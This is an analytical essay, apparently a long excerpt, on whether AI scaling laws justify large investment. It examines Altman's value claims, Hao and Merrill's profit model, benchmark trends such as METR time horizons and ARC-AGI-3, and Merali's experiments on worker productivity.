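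A developer can also let a finished model use more compute on each question, usually by having it write out intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues say this has produced especially large gains in mathematics, software and science, but they give no fitted curve. Lu notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for this kind of scaling.

In the simplest version, the model tries the same question many times. If it has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N. Cheng and colleagues measured this for up to 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model solved 3.8 percent of problems on one attempt and 34.0 percent within 1,024. If every problem had had a 3.8 percent chance of success, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. So the model's ability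 was concentrated in about a third of the problems, and no reasonable number of further attempts would have solved most of the rest. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the success rates rose to 9.9 percent on one attempt and 51.0 percent within 1,024. On many other tasks, especially in mathematics, training raised the one-attempt rate but lowered the 1,024-attempt rate.

Repeated attempts help in practice only if there is a way to identify the correct one. The developer also pays for the compute used to answer every question, whereas it pays for training only once, however many users there are.

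### Has scaling slowed down?

The formulas have predicted diminishing returns in loss since 2020, so those returns aren't evidence of a slowdown. The pattern would break if loss stopped falling sooner than the curve predicts, and the public tests of 2026 show no sign of that. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model beat its forecast, and the Delphi runs stayed close to their team's forecast up to 10^23 operations. But those tests are much smaller than the leading companies' runs, and the companies publish few of their loss figures.

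People who see diminishing returns from larger training runs often point to GPT-4.5. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. This counts against the commercial return on larger runs, but not against the relation between compute and loss. The shortage of new text is a stronger reason to expect trouble, since it limits training data, one of the two quantities in the formula. Reinforcement learning, which has supplied much of the recent improvement, also has limits, and spending on it can't keep growing faster than everything else. If it starts at 3.75 percent of the cost of initial training, a 27-fold increase makes the two equally expensive.

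Measured abilities have nevertheless kept rising quickly. METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially in May 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that more compute in initial training was still improving models, and that improvement was increasingly coming from later stages. They considered a stall, slower progress, continued rapid progress and acceleration all plausible by 2030. In a pilot study, forecasters gave a median probability of 20 percent that six years' worth of progress would happen in two, and a group of especially accurate generalists gave 8 percent.

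The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Rising abilities come from a combination of larger training runs, better methods, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but the scaling laws for loss describe only the effect of larger training runs. Outsiders can't tell from the abilities alone how much each contributed, so a company could report steady progress while the return on larger training runs was falling.

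## How do AI companies and investors use scaling curves to justify spending?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short argument for ever-larger investment in AI in February 2025. Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, made these claims about the economics of AI:

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
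3. The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature".

Altman therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". His earlier essay, *The Intelligence Age*, said only that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and received more resources. The 2025 essay adds a claim about value, which any argument that scaling justifies spending needs.

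Altman appeals to a fitted curve only in his claim about intelligence. He writes that the scaling laws are accurate over many orders of magnitude, which fairly describes the general shape of the loss curves. But he doesn't say how to measure intelligence. If it means a reduction in loss, it doesn't follow a logarithm. A logarithm gives the same gain for every tenfold increase in compute, but under the Chinchilla formula each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. He also counts the compute a model uses to answer questions among the resources, and researchers have no agreed formula for that.

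Altman's claim that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold each year rests on one example. Between early 2023 and mid-2024, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the price per token fell about 150-fold. At the claimed rate, it would have fallen only 18- to 32-fold over those 15 to 18 months. Falling prices also reduce the seller's revenue unless use grows in proportion. If the price falls tenfold and customers use five times as much, revenue halves. Altman gives no figure for the growth in use.

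### When does value grow faster than spending?

Suppose that each tenfold increase in spending, C, adds one unit to a model's intelligence, I, so that I = log₁₀ C. If value is exponential in intelligence, each unit of intelligence multiplies value by the same factor, m. Value is then proportional to m^I, which equals C^k, where k = log₁₀ m. This is a power law, and value grows faster than spending only if k is greater than 1, meaning that each tenfold increase in spending brings more than a tenfold increase in value.

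Suppose that $1 billion of spending creates $2 billion of value. The table shows what happens to value, in billions of dollars, as spending rises:

| Each tenfold increase multiplies value by | k | Spending 1 | Spending 10 | Spending 100 | Spending 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 2 | 40 | 800 | 16,000 |
| 5, then 10, then 20 | rising | 2 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |

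In the top row, value is exponential in intelligence, yet spending $100 billion loses $50 billion. Exponential value is therefore not enough to support Altman's conclusion, which is why the word "super-exponential" matters. In the bottom row, the factor by which value multiplies keeps rising. Once that factor stays above ten, each tenfold increase in spending returns more per dollar than the one before, without limit, so a company that could raise the money should always keep increasing its spending.

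But the factor could take a very long time to pass ten. If it started at 2 and rose by one with each tenfold increase in spending, it would reach 11 on the tenth increase, when spending would be ten billion times its starting level and far larger than the world economy. The factor could also rise for a while and settle at 8, in which case the returns on larger investments would never catch up with their cost. Critical mass in Metcalfe's law has the same weakness. Under the formula, a large enough network always pays, but a founder needs to know whether it pays at a size somebody can afford.

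The final formula relates value directly to spending and no longer includes intelligence. Someone who measured intelligence on a different scale would need a different claim about its value to reach the same result. To test the argument, a researcher would have to fit a curve to spending and value, and Altman offers no such curve. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years of experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a million of them. Unless the copies help each other, a million are worth at most about a million times as much as one, so the example supports running many copies of a good model more than training a bigger one.

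The picture does suggest how a small gain in ability could raise value steeply. An agent that completes 90 percent of a job still needs an engineer to find and fix the rest, whereas one that completes all of it can save all of the engineer's time. But this jump happens once for each type of job. For value to follow a smooth super-exponential curve, new and more valuable jobs would have to keep coming within reach.

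Altman also writes about "socioeconomic" value, which includes much more than what OpenAI's investors could earn. He thinks AI may resemble the transistor, whose gains are "very widely distributed" and whose makers few people think about. If he is right, the social value of AI could rise super-exponentially while its private value did not, and a private investor would still have a reason to stop.

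### Falling costs as a reason to spend more

A company can have good reason to raise its spending every year even if k is less than 1. Each extra dollar then brings in less than the one before, so profit is highest when the last dollar spent brings in exactly one dollar. If better chips and methods make each dollar buy E times as much effective compute, the most profitable amount to spend rises by a factor of E^(k/(1 − k)).

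| k | Value gained from ten times the compute | Growth in best spending if efficiency rises 4.1-fold a year | The same if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | 1.8 times a year | 2.7 times a year |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4.1 times a year | 10 times a year |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 27 times a year | 215 times a year |

The 4.1 figure multiplies a threefold annual gain from better training methods by a 1.37-fold gain in the arithmetic that a dollar of hardware can do. Altman's tenfold figure may overstate the gain in efficiency because it describes prices, which can also fall when competition reduces profits. With either figure, investment can grow exponentially without super-exponential value. But on this version of the argument, spending should stop growing when efficiency stops improving.

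Hao and Merrill (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. They also discuss Altman's essay, writing that his claim about value "does not seem well-defined". In their model, a company without competitors sells tokens to customers, who each buy only if the language model's quality exceeds their personal minimum. The company chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Exponential growth in training expenditure can then maximise profit, provided that hardware or training methods keep improving exponentially and the supply of text doesn't run out. Once text is the limit, cheaper hardware lowers the most profitable training budget, because the same training run costs less.

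The model also shows roughly how steep Altman's curve would have to be. In the most generous case that Hao and Merrill analyse, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. A better model then lets the company raise both its price and its sales, so revenue grows as the square of quality. Because quality grows only as about the 0.15 power of training compute, revenue grows as about the 0.3 power of compute, as in the top row of the table above. For k to exceed 1, the price customers will pay would have to rise faster than the cube of quality. Hao and Merrill call anything steeper than proportional an unconventional assumption, though one that might suit someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative. They also leave out the possibility that better models speed up the research behind the next ones.

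They found that the present growth in training compute, about fivefold a year, is profitable under their most generous assumptions about demand, but would not be if hardware progress stalled. The first result is weaker than it looks, because their limits are upper bounds and the most profitable rate can be much lower. They also treat a threefold annual saving in compute as raising a model's quality by 73 percent, when their own formula implies about 18 percent. With that correction, and ignoring the cost of answering customers' queries, the most profitable training budget in the generous case grows about 1.8-fold a year. Actual budgets grow about 3.6-fold a year, if compute rises fivefold and hardware gives 1.37 times as much per dollar. Growth in the number of customers could close that gap, since their analysis assumes a market of fixed size.

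### Appeals to the curve

According to Bengio and colleagues, many developers and investors use the scaling laws to guide major investment decisions because of the laws' long record. They caution that the laws predict technical measurements, not value to users, so economic returns may not rise smoothly with training compute.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point in late 2024, telling an audience that scaling laws are "not physical laws" but observations that have held for a long time, as Moore's law did. He welcomed some scepticism about them. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes the speech as a sign that the industry was losing confidence in scaling. But Nadella went on to name another quantity to scale, the compute a model uses while it reasons about a question.

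That reply shows how companies can still argue for spending when any one curve runs into trouble. If returns from larger training runs disappoint, a company can point to reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. Both can improve a model, but each needs its own evidence. The long record of the loss curve is not evidence for either, and the fits for reinforcement learning cover a far shorter range.

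In 2024, Elon Musk projected that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In February 2025, he promoted his company's Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, as the smartest AI on Earth. If all that compute had gone into initial training, the 2022 Chinchilla constants would predict that the loss above its theoretical minimum would fall by about a third. The formula doesn't include dates or compare AI with people, so Musk's forecast needed some other basis.

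Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scale would produce human-level general intelligence. He objected that the measurements that improve with scale are of word prediction, which he does not equate with comprehension. He attributed the price war then under way to every company knowing roughly the same recipe, and he expected a major correction, "possibly soon". AI systems kept improving quickly after he wrote, which counts against his picture of an industry making only mild improvements. However, his target was "pure scaling", and much of the later progress came from other methods. His explanation of the price war doesn't depend on how capable the models become.

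### Appeals to demand, contracts and rivals

The same people also make claims about how much AI customers will use. Altman has described demand for tokens as "uncapped", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has spoken of a "double exponential" in token growth. A literal double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), goes from 2 to 65,536 in four steps and passes four billion on the fifth. People with limited budgets cannot increase their purchases that fast for long. Huang may have meant two exponentials multiplied together, such as growth in users and growth in tokens per user, which would give an ordinary exponential with a faster rate. Either version describes growth over time, not how value changes with the size of a model.

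Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its reasons for spending in *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that improves AI. The company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

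With a loop of that kind, a larger model would be worth what customers pay for it plus whatever it saved on building its successor, so k could be greater than 1 even if customers' demand rose slowly. But to show this, a company would need a curve relating a model's ability to the speed of later research, which the scaling laws for loss don't provide. The warning about rivals is a separate reason for spending, and it would apply even if the returns to a larger model were poor.

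The founders' letter that Anthropic published for the share sale also says that AI, if people manage it well, could "greatly increase economic growth rates" and bring cures for major diseases within reach. The passage doesn't quantify the value of these social gains or connect it to the amount of compute.

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute in the expectation that its growth would continue, and that its annual revenue must also reach hundreds of billions to recoup the money. Extending a revenue curve can be as risky as extending any other. Revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and about 1.45-fold from the second to the third. Four more quarters at the faster rate would multiply it by about 37, and four at the slower rate by about 4.4. Once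 a company has signed its contracts, it must pay for the compute however fast its revenue grows.

PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service. If the margin were below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of the company's fair value would fall by 70 to 81 percent. Investors can use scaling laws as a reason to expect better models, and so to believe the revenue forecast, but the valuation itself depends on sales and costs.

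An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* gives a simpler reason to build, which is that Anthropic can't sell its product without the computing capacity. A company turning customers away should add data centres even if larger models are no better than current ones. This is probably the most secure argument for spending, since it relies on customers who already want to buy, but it justifies only enough capacity to serve them, not a training run ten times larger than the last.

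### Simon White's three assumptions

Simon White, a strategist at Bloomberg, thinks the case for AI investment assumes that token use will keep growing, scaling laws will keep holding, and the range of tasks AI can do will keep expanding. If any of these assumptions fails, investors may have to revalue the whole sector. Li Jia summarised White's argument in September 2026 in *数万亿美元AI投资押注了什么* ("What are trillions of dollars of AI investment betting on?") for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

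White starts from the premise that demand for compute roughly equals the number of tasks worth doing with AI multiplied by the compute each task needs. Optimists cite the Jevons paradox, in which people find so many new uses for a resource that becomes cheaper to use that total consumption rises. White accepts that this has happened with AI so far, but points out that it can't continue without enough new tasks. If the compute needed for each task falls tenfold, the number of tasks has to rise more than tenfold for total demand to grow. Recent falls in token prices could mean that supply is already growing faster than demand, though they could equally come from the lower costs that Altman describes.

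If scaling stopped working, White expects training to decline first. By his account, training uses about 20 to 40 percent of tokens, so halving it would cut total use by only 10 to 20 percent. The larger loss would come from investors owning a different kind of business. A company whose models had stopped improving would mainly sell answers from existing models, and White doubts that this could justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

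White's case for a limit on tasks is less convincing. He cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who compared raising intelligence to polishing a ball to make it rounder, with each further improvement mattering less. This contradicts Altman's claim about the shape of the value curve and has no more data behind it. White also notes that many real problems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find the answer than working through every step. Such problems limit what a language model can do by spotting patterns, but they don't obviously reduce demand for compute, since working through every step may take a lot of it.

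White finds some support in share prices. During 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of profits at AI companies, yet the ratio of share price to expected profit fell. For example, if expected profits rise by half and the share price by a fifth, the ratio falls by a fifth. Investors may be growing less confident about the distant future, or they may fear that competition will reduce profit margins, and the ratio alone can't distinguish the two.

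The assumptions about scaling and tasks are easy to confuse because people usually expect a better model to do more jobs. Researchers have tested the scaling laws on models far larger than the ones used to fit them, but they tested predictions of loss, not of which jobs a model can do. A model could follow its loss curve exactly without becoming able to do any new job that someone would pay for.

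## Does a lower loss mean more useful AI?

Loss measures only how well a model predicts the next piece of text, while people who buy AI services pay for finished work. For a lower loss to make AI more useful, it has to raise a model's scores on tests of ability, and higher scores have to mean that people get more done. Researchers have measured both relationships, and each is much less regular than the curve of loss against compute.

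### Smooth loss and uneven scores

Most tests mark an answer right or wrong, and a right answer usually takes several correct steps. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake, it completes a 20-step task with probability p^20. The table shows four hypothetical models, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
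|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step questions | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 20-step tasks | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% |
| 100-step tasks | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 8% |

The underlying improvement is the same each time, but progress appears to slow on one-step questions, with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points, and appears rapid on 20-step tasks. On 100-step tasks, scores barely change until Model 4, which seems to have acquired a new ability. Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly at a larger scale "emergent", and some of them may have the same explanation.

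A lower loss can also leave a test score unchanged, because loss is an average over every kind of text. If one token in 10,000 comes from chemistry, and a model's loss on chemistry falls from 2 to 1, its average loss falls by only 0.0001. Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute lowers the average by 0.067, or 670 times as much. A model could therefore become far better at chemistry while its average loss barely changes, or cut its average loss substantially without improving at chemistry.

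### A score that has to flatten

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in knowledge and reasoning, against training compute, and concluded that each tenfold increase in compute now adds one to two percentage points. That figure is a rough average, since the gain on the fitted curve shrinks about 3.6-fold with every tenfold increase, from about 12 points at 10^25 operations to 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

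Shukla fitted this S-curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 operations and Claude 4.1 at about ten times that, and set its ceiling near 95 percent. Two points can't show where an S-curve levels off, so the small gains it predicts come largely from the choice of curve. Shukla also tried several other families of curves and found that they converged at high compute, but those have ceilings too.

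The calculation also applies an exponent of 0.34 to compute, but in the formula it comes from, by Hoffmann and colleagues, that is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about 0.155. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute would remove 54 percent of the loss above the floor instead of 30 percent, so the calculated loss approaches the floor too quickly.

A better fit would flatten as well, because no score can exceed 100 percent. A five-point gain halves a model's errors if it starts at 90 percent, but removes only a tenth of them if it starts at 50. An exam also can't measure ability beyond its hardest question. Scores level off in the same way whether models are approaching a real limit or have outgrown the exam, and a harder exam can distinguish the two.

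ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to solve unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the test launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. According to two November posts by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had by then reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent. A reader who had only the MMLU-Pro curve from 2025 would not have expected these results.

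Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the earlier GPT-6 Astra a "meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the same model 62.7 percent with the harness that the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own. The rise in scores since March is strong evidence against a general slowdown, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from larger training runs.

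### Tasks that take a week

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, since it is a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against the time a skilled person needs, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50 percent. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

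The tasks can run out, however, and METR's nearly did, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of 2026. By early March, METR already estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Models had solved so much of the test that the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

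METR then added much longer tasks and published a new chart in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

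The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the chart after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

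A fast-rising horizon is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but it is little help to an investor assessing the scaling argument, because the chart plots horizons against release date rather than training compute.

### Small new models and large old ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the connection between size and ability. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarising her paper *On the slow death of scaling*, reports that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions. Hooker also plotted two years of entries to a public leaderboard and found that compact models consistently beat larger predecessors. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from initial training, and that results on the tasks people care about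 are "murky or inconsistent".

The examples are less damaging to the scaling laws than they look, because the formula depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Under the 2022 constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a loss 0.25 above the floor, compared with 0.27 for a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. The smaller model would also use about twice as much compute. Somebody who ranks models by parameters would see its lower loss as a failure of scaling, although the scaling law predicts it.

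Newer models also benefit from better data and methods, which move the whole curve down. If these cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a model built two years later needs a ninth as much. Comparing models of different ages mixes this saving with the effect of size. A fair test compares small and large models built by the same method at the same time. The families of models used to fit the scaling curves allow this comparison, and in them the larger training runs reach a lower loss.

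This reply supports the curve more than the investment, because a company that spends heavily on a large model still has to earn the money back before a cheaper one catches up. It also doesn't answer Hooker's other objection, that a model with a predictably lower loss may have no predictable advantage at a particular job.

GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of a technical success that did not last as a product. Bengio and colleagues, as noted earlier, found its gains consistent with the scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it. The withdrawal alone doesn't show whether customers noticed too little improvement or noticed it but found the model too expensive. The second is possible because larger models take more computing to run. If a developer spends ten times the training compute and splits the increase evenly between model size and training data, the model has 3.2 times as many parameters,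 and each answer takes about 3.2 times as much computing to produce. Under the 2022 constants, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.6 to 15.7 percent in the example given earlier.

### Experiments with professionals

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) has come closest to measuring a scaling curve for economic output. Merali recruited 300 professional translators through freelance websites. Each translated one text unaided, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no help, assigned at random. The models differed widely in training compute. Translators received a bonus for work that three experienced professionals graded at 6 or more out of 7, which gave them a reason to work carefully as well as quickly.

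In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) did much the same with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks included revising financial reports, evaluating contracts and testing statistical hypotheses.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10 minutes without AI | 26 minutes |
| Effect of ten times the compute on time | 12.3% less | 6.3% less |
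| Chance of a result this large if compute had no effect | 0.1% | about 31% |
| Effect of ten times the compute on grades | 0.25 points higher out of 7 | None |

Access to any model made a large difference. Translators finished 31 percent faster, and the second group's pay per minute, before bonuses, rose by 81 percent. The effect of a larger model, which the scaling argument depends on, was much smaller, and in the second experiment it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement to compute and 44 percent to better methods, but this split depends on the uncertain estimate.

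Random assignment made the comparison between people fair, but it did not apply to the models' compute. Models with more compute also tended to be newer and to use better methods, so the measured effect of compute may include some of the effect of those methods. The same problem arose with Facebook, where users and experience grew together. Recruiting more participants would not solve this problem, because the study would still compare only 13 models.

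In the second experiment, Merali had graders mark the quality of what each model produced alone on analytical tasks that needed no outside tools. Grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People working without AI averaged 3.52. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

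Merali's explanation is that people can improve only work slightly better than their own. The participants may also have rushed, since finishing faster raised their pay per minute. Either way, at least on tasks like these, an employer could gain more from a larger model by letting it work alone than by giving it to staff. Experiments in which people work with the model may therefore not capture the full value of scale.

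Ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1 percent for translators who were slower than the median on the unaided text, and by 4.9 percent for the faster half. In both experiments, the benefit of a larger model depended heavily on who was using it.

These figures allow a rough test of Altman's claim about value. For value to grow faster than spending, each tenfold increase in spending has to multiply value by more than ten. Translators earned 16.1 percent more per minute for each tenfold increase in compute, or 1.16 times as much. Those earnings include what they could have made without AI, so a better comparison uses only the part that AI added. In the second experiment, AI added 56 cents a minute to basic pay, bringing it to $1.24. A 6.3 percent gain on that total would add about 8 cents more, multiplying the value AI added by about 1.14.

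The true figure for the economy is probably higher. The participants in these experiments all did the same tasks, so the results leave out any new work that only a larger model could do, and any new customers it would attract. They also used an ordinary text chat with few tools, on tasks that took less than an hour. But the gap between 1.14 and 10 is very large, and anyone who thinks new uses will close it needs evidence about those uses.

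In the second paper, Merali projects that AI will raise American productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The projection starts from the finding that each year of model progress cut task time by 8 percent. If that continued for five years, a worker with AI would produce 2.75 times as much per hour as one without it, a gain of 175 percent. Merali multiplies this gain by the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI affects and by labour's 57 percent share of the cost to get the 20 percent.

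That calculation is based on cost savings, and no employer can save 175 percent of the cost of labour. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour saves 64 percent of the labour on each task. With 64 percent in place of 175, the same multiplication gives about 7 percent. The gain would be larger if people bought more of whatever became cheaper. The projection also assumes that a trend estimated from about three years of models will continue. The translation paper extrapolated further, to models trained with 10^30 operations, about 100,000 times as many as the largest model in its experiment.

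### Tests built from real work

Merali objects that tests of economically valuable work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, usually grade what a model produces on its own. These tests are still closer to paid work than exams are, and recent scores on them are much lower than scores on older exams. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a test from 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12 percent. They designed the test to be hard for leading models, so the low score mainly shows how much room for improvement remains.

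*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a simpler trial at the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff's work and compared the results with the standard it expects of an employee. None of the models met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index, which combines scores from many tests.

Internal figures from AI companies show the same pattern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

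An employer may care more about how long a task can be before the agents become unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR's measure of this length at 80 percent success. For September 2026, an estimate based on METR's chart puts the length at 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes for Google's. When Naam compared the same models, the METR-based estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

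Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on Epoch's index, and METR had warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A company's list of real tasks may also include some that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But METR gives reasons to expect a large gap. Its tasks come with clear instructions and answers a program can check, and its agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Its human times come from people new to the task, who take longer than staff who already know the project.

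Models also lag most on work that a program can't check, according to METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, so it has improved models' coding and mathematics much faster than their ability to choose research questions.

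The same news report mentions a heavily redacted METR study that suggests AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This gives some support to Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI, but a single estimate for one company doesn't show how the pace changes with the size of the model. OpenAI is more cautious about its own figures. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures.

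### More code than software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured a similar gap among software developers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If both figures describe the same developers, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

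Besides writing code, a software team has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and fix what users complain about. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the other work takes as long as before. The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77 percent, of the original time, so the team can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the team could produce only 56 percent more.

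The 36 percent is an assumption chosen to match the result, and other explanations are possible. Developers may use AI to write code that nobody needs, or releases may increase later than code output does. In the imaginary team, though, a model that wrote code twice as fast again would increase releases by only about 9 percent, while one that could also review and test would increase them much more. In that case, the value of a better model depends on which parts of the job it can take over, which a curve of loss against compute doesn't show.

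## At what scale would a larger model stop paying for itself?

A larger model stops paying for itself when the next dollar spent on training brings in less than a dollar of extra earnings. To find that point, a company needs to know how much better the model will be and how much more customers will pay for it. Hao and Merrill write a formula for each and look for the model size that earns the most. Their answer depends mainly on one number, γ (gamma), which nobody has measured.

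### From quality to profit

Their company is a monopolist that chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t to sell. Quality q is the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^β, where a and b describe how well the company's methods turn parameters and text into quality. When the two terms are equal, increasing only n or only d doesn't raise quality, so the company increases both together. (In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, more of either always helps a little.) With both exponents near 0.3, ten times the training compute multiplies quality by about 1.4.

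γ describes how customers' minimum qualities are spread. If γ is −1, they are spread evenly, and each extra unit of quality adds the same number of customers. If γ is 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number, and if γ is 1, each doubling adds half as many as the one before. The number of customers won is f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ, which becomes the natural logarithm of q when γ is 0, and the highest price the company can charge is proportional to this number.

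| Quality q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(q) if γ = −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| f(q) if γ = 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| f(q) if γ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Hao and Merrill assume that γ is −1 or higher, so that demand never rises faster than quality. (One line of their introduction has the sign reversed.)

To sell more tokens, the company has to lower its price, which is ω × f(q) − δ × t. Here ω sets the general level of prices and δ sets how far the price must drop for each extra token sold. Training takes 6nd operations and answering customers takes 2nt. If a dollar buys E operations, then

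profit = (ω f(q) − δt) × t − (6nd + 2nt)/E

For any given model, the best number of tokens to sell is (ω f(q) − 2n/E)/(2δ), and putting that into the formula leaves

profit = (ω f(q) − 2n/E)²/(4δ) − 6nd/E

The first part is the company's earnings from sales after the cost of answering customers, and the second is the cost of training. Even at γ = −1, these earnings grow only as about the 0.3 power of the training budget, as noted earlier, so the cost of training eventually exceeds them.

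In this invented example, a training budget of $1 billion produces a model with a quality of 2, where 1 is the level at which the first customer buys, and the company earns $10 billion from sales. The table ignores the cost of answering customers.

| | γ = −1 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings with a $1 billion budget | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| With $10 billion | $33 billion | $22 billion | $17 billion |
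| With $100 billion | $89 billion | $40 billion | $22 billion |
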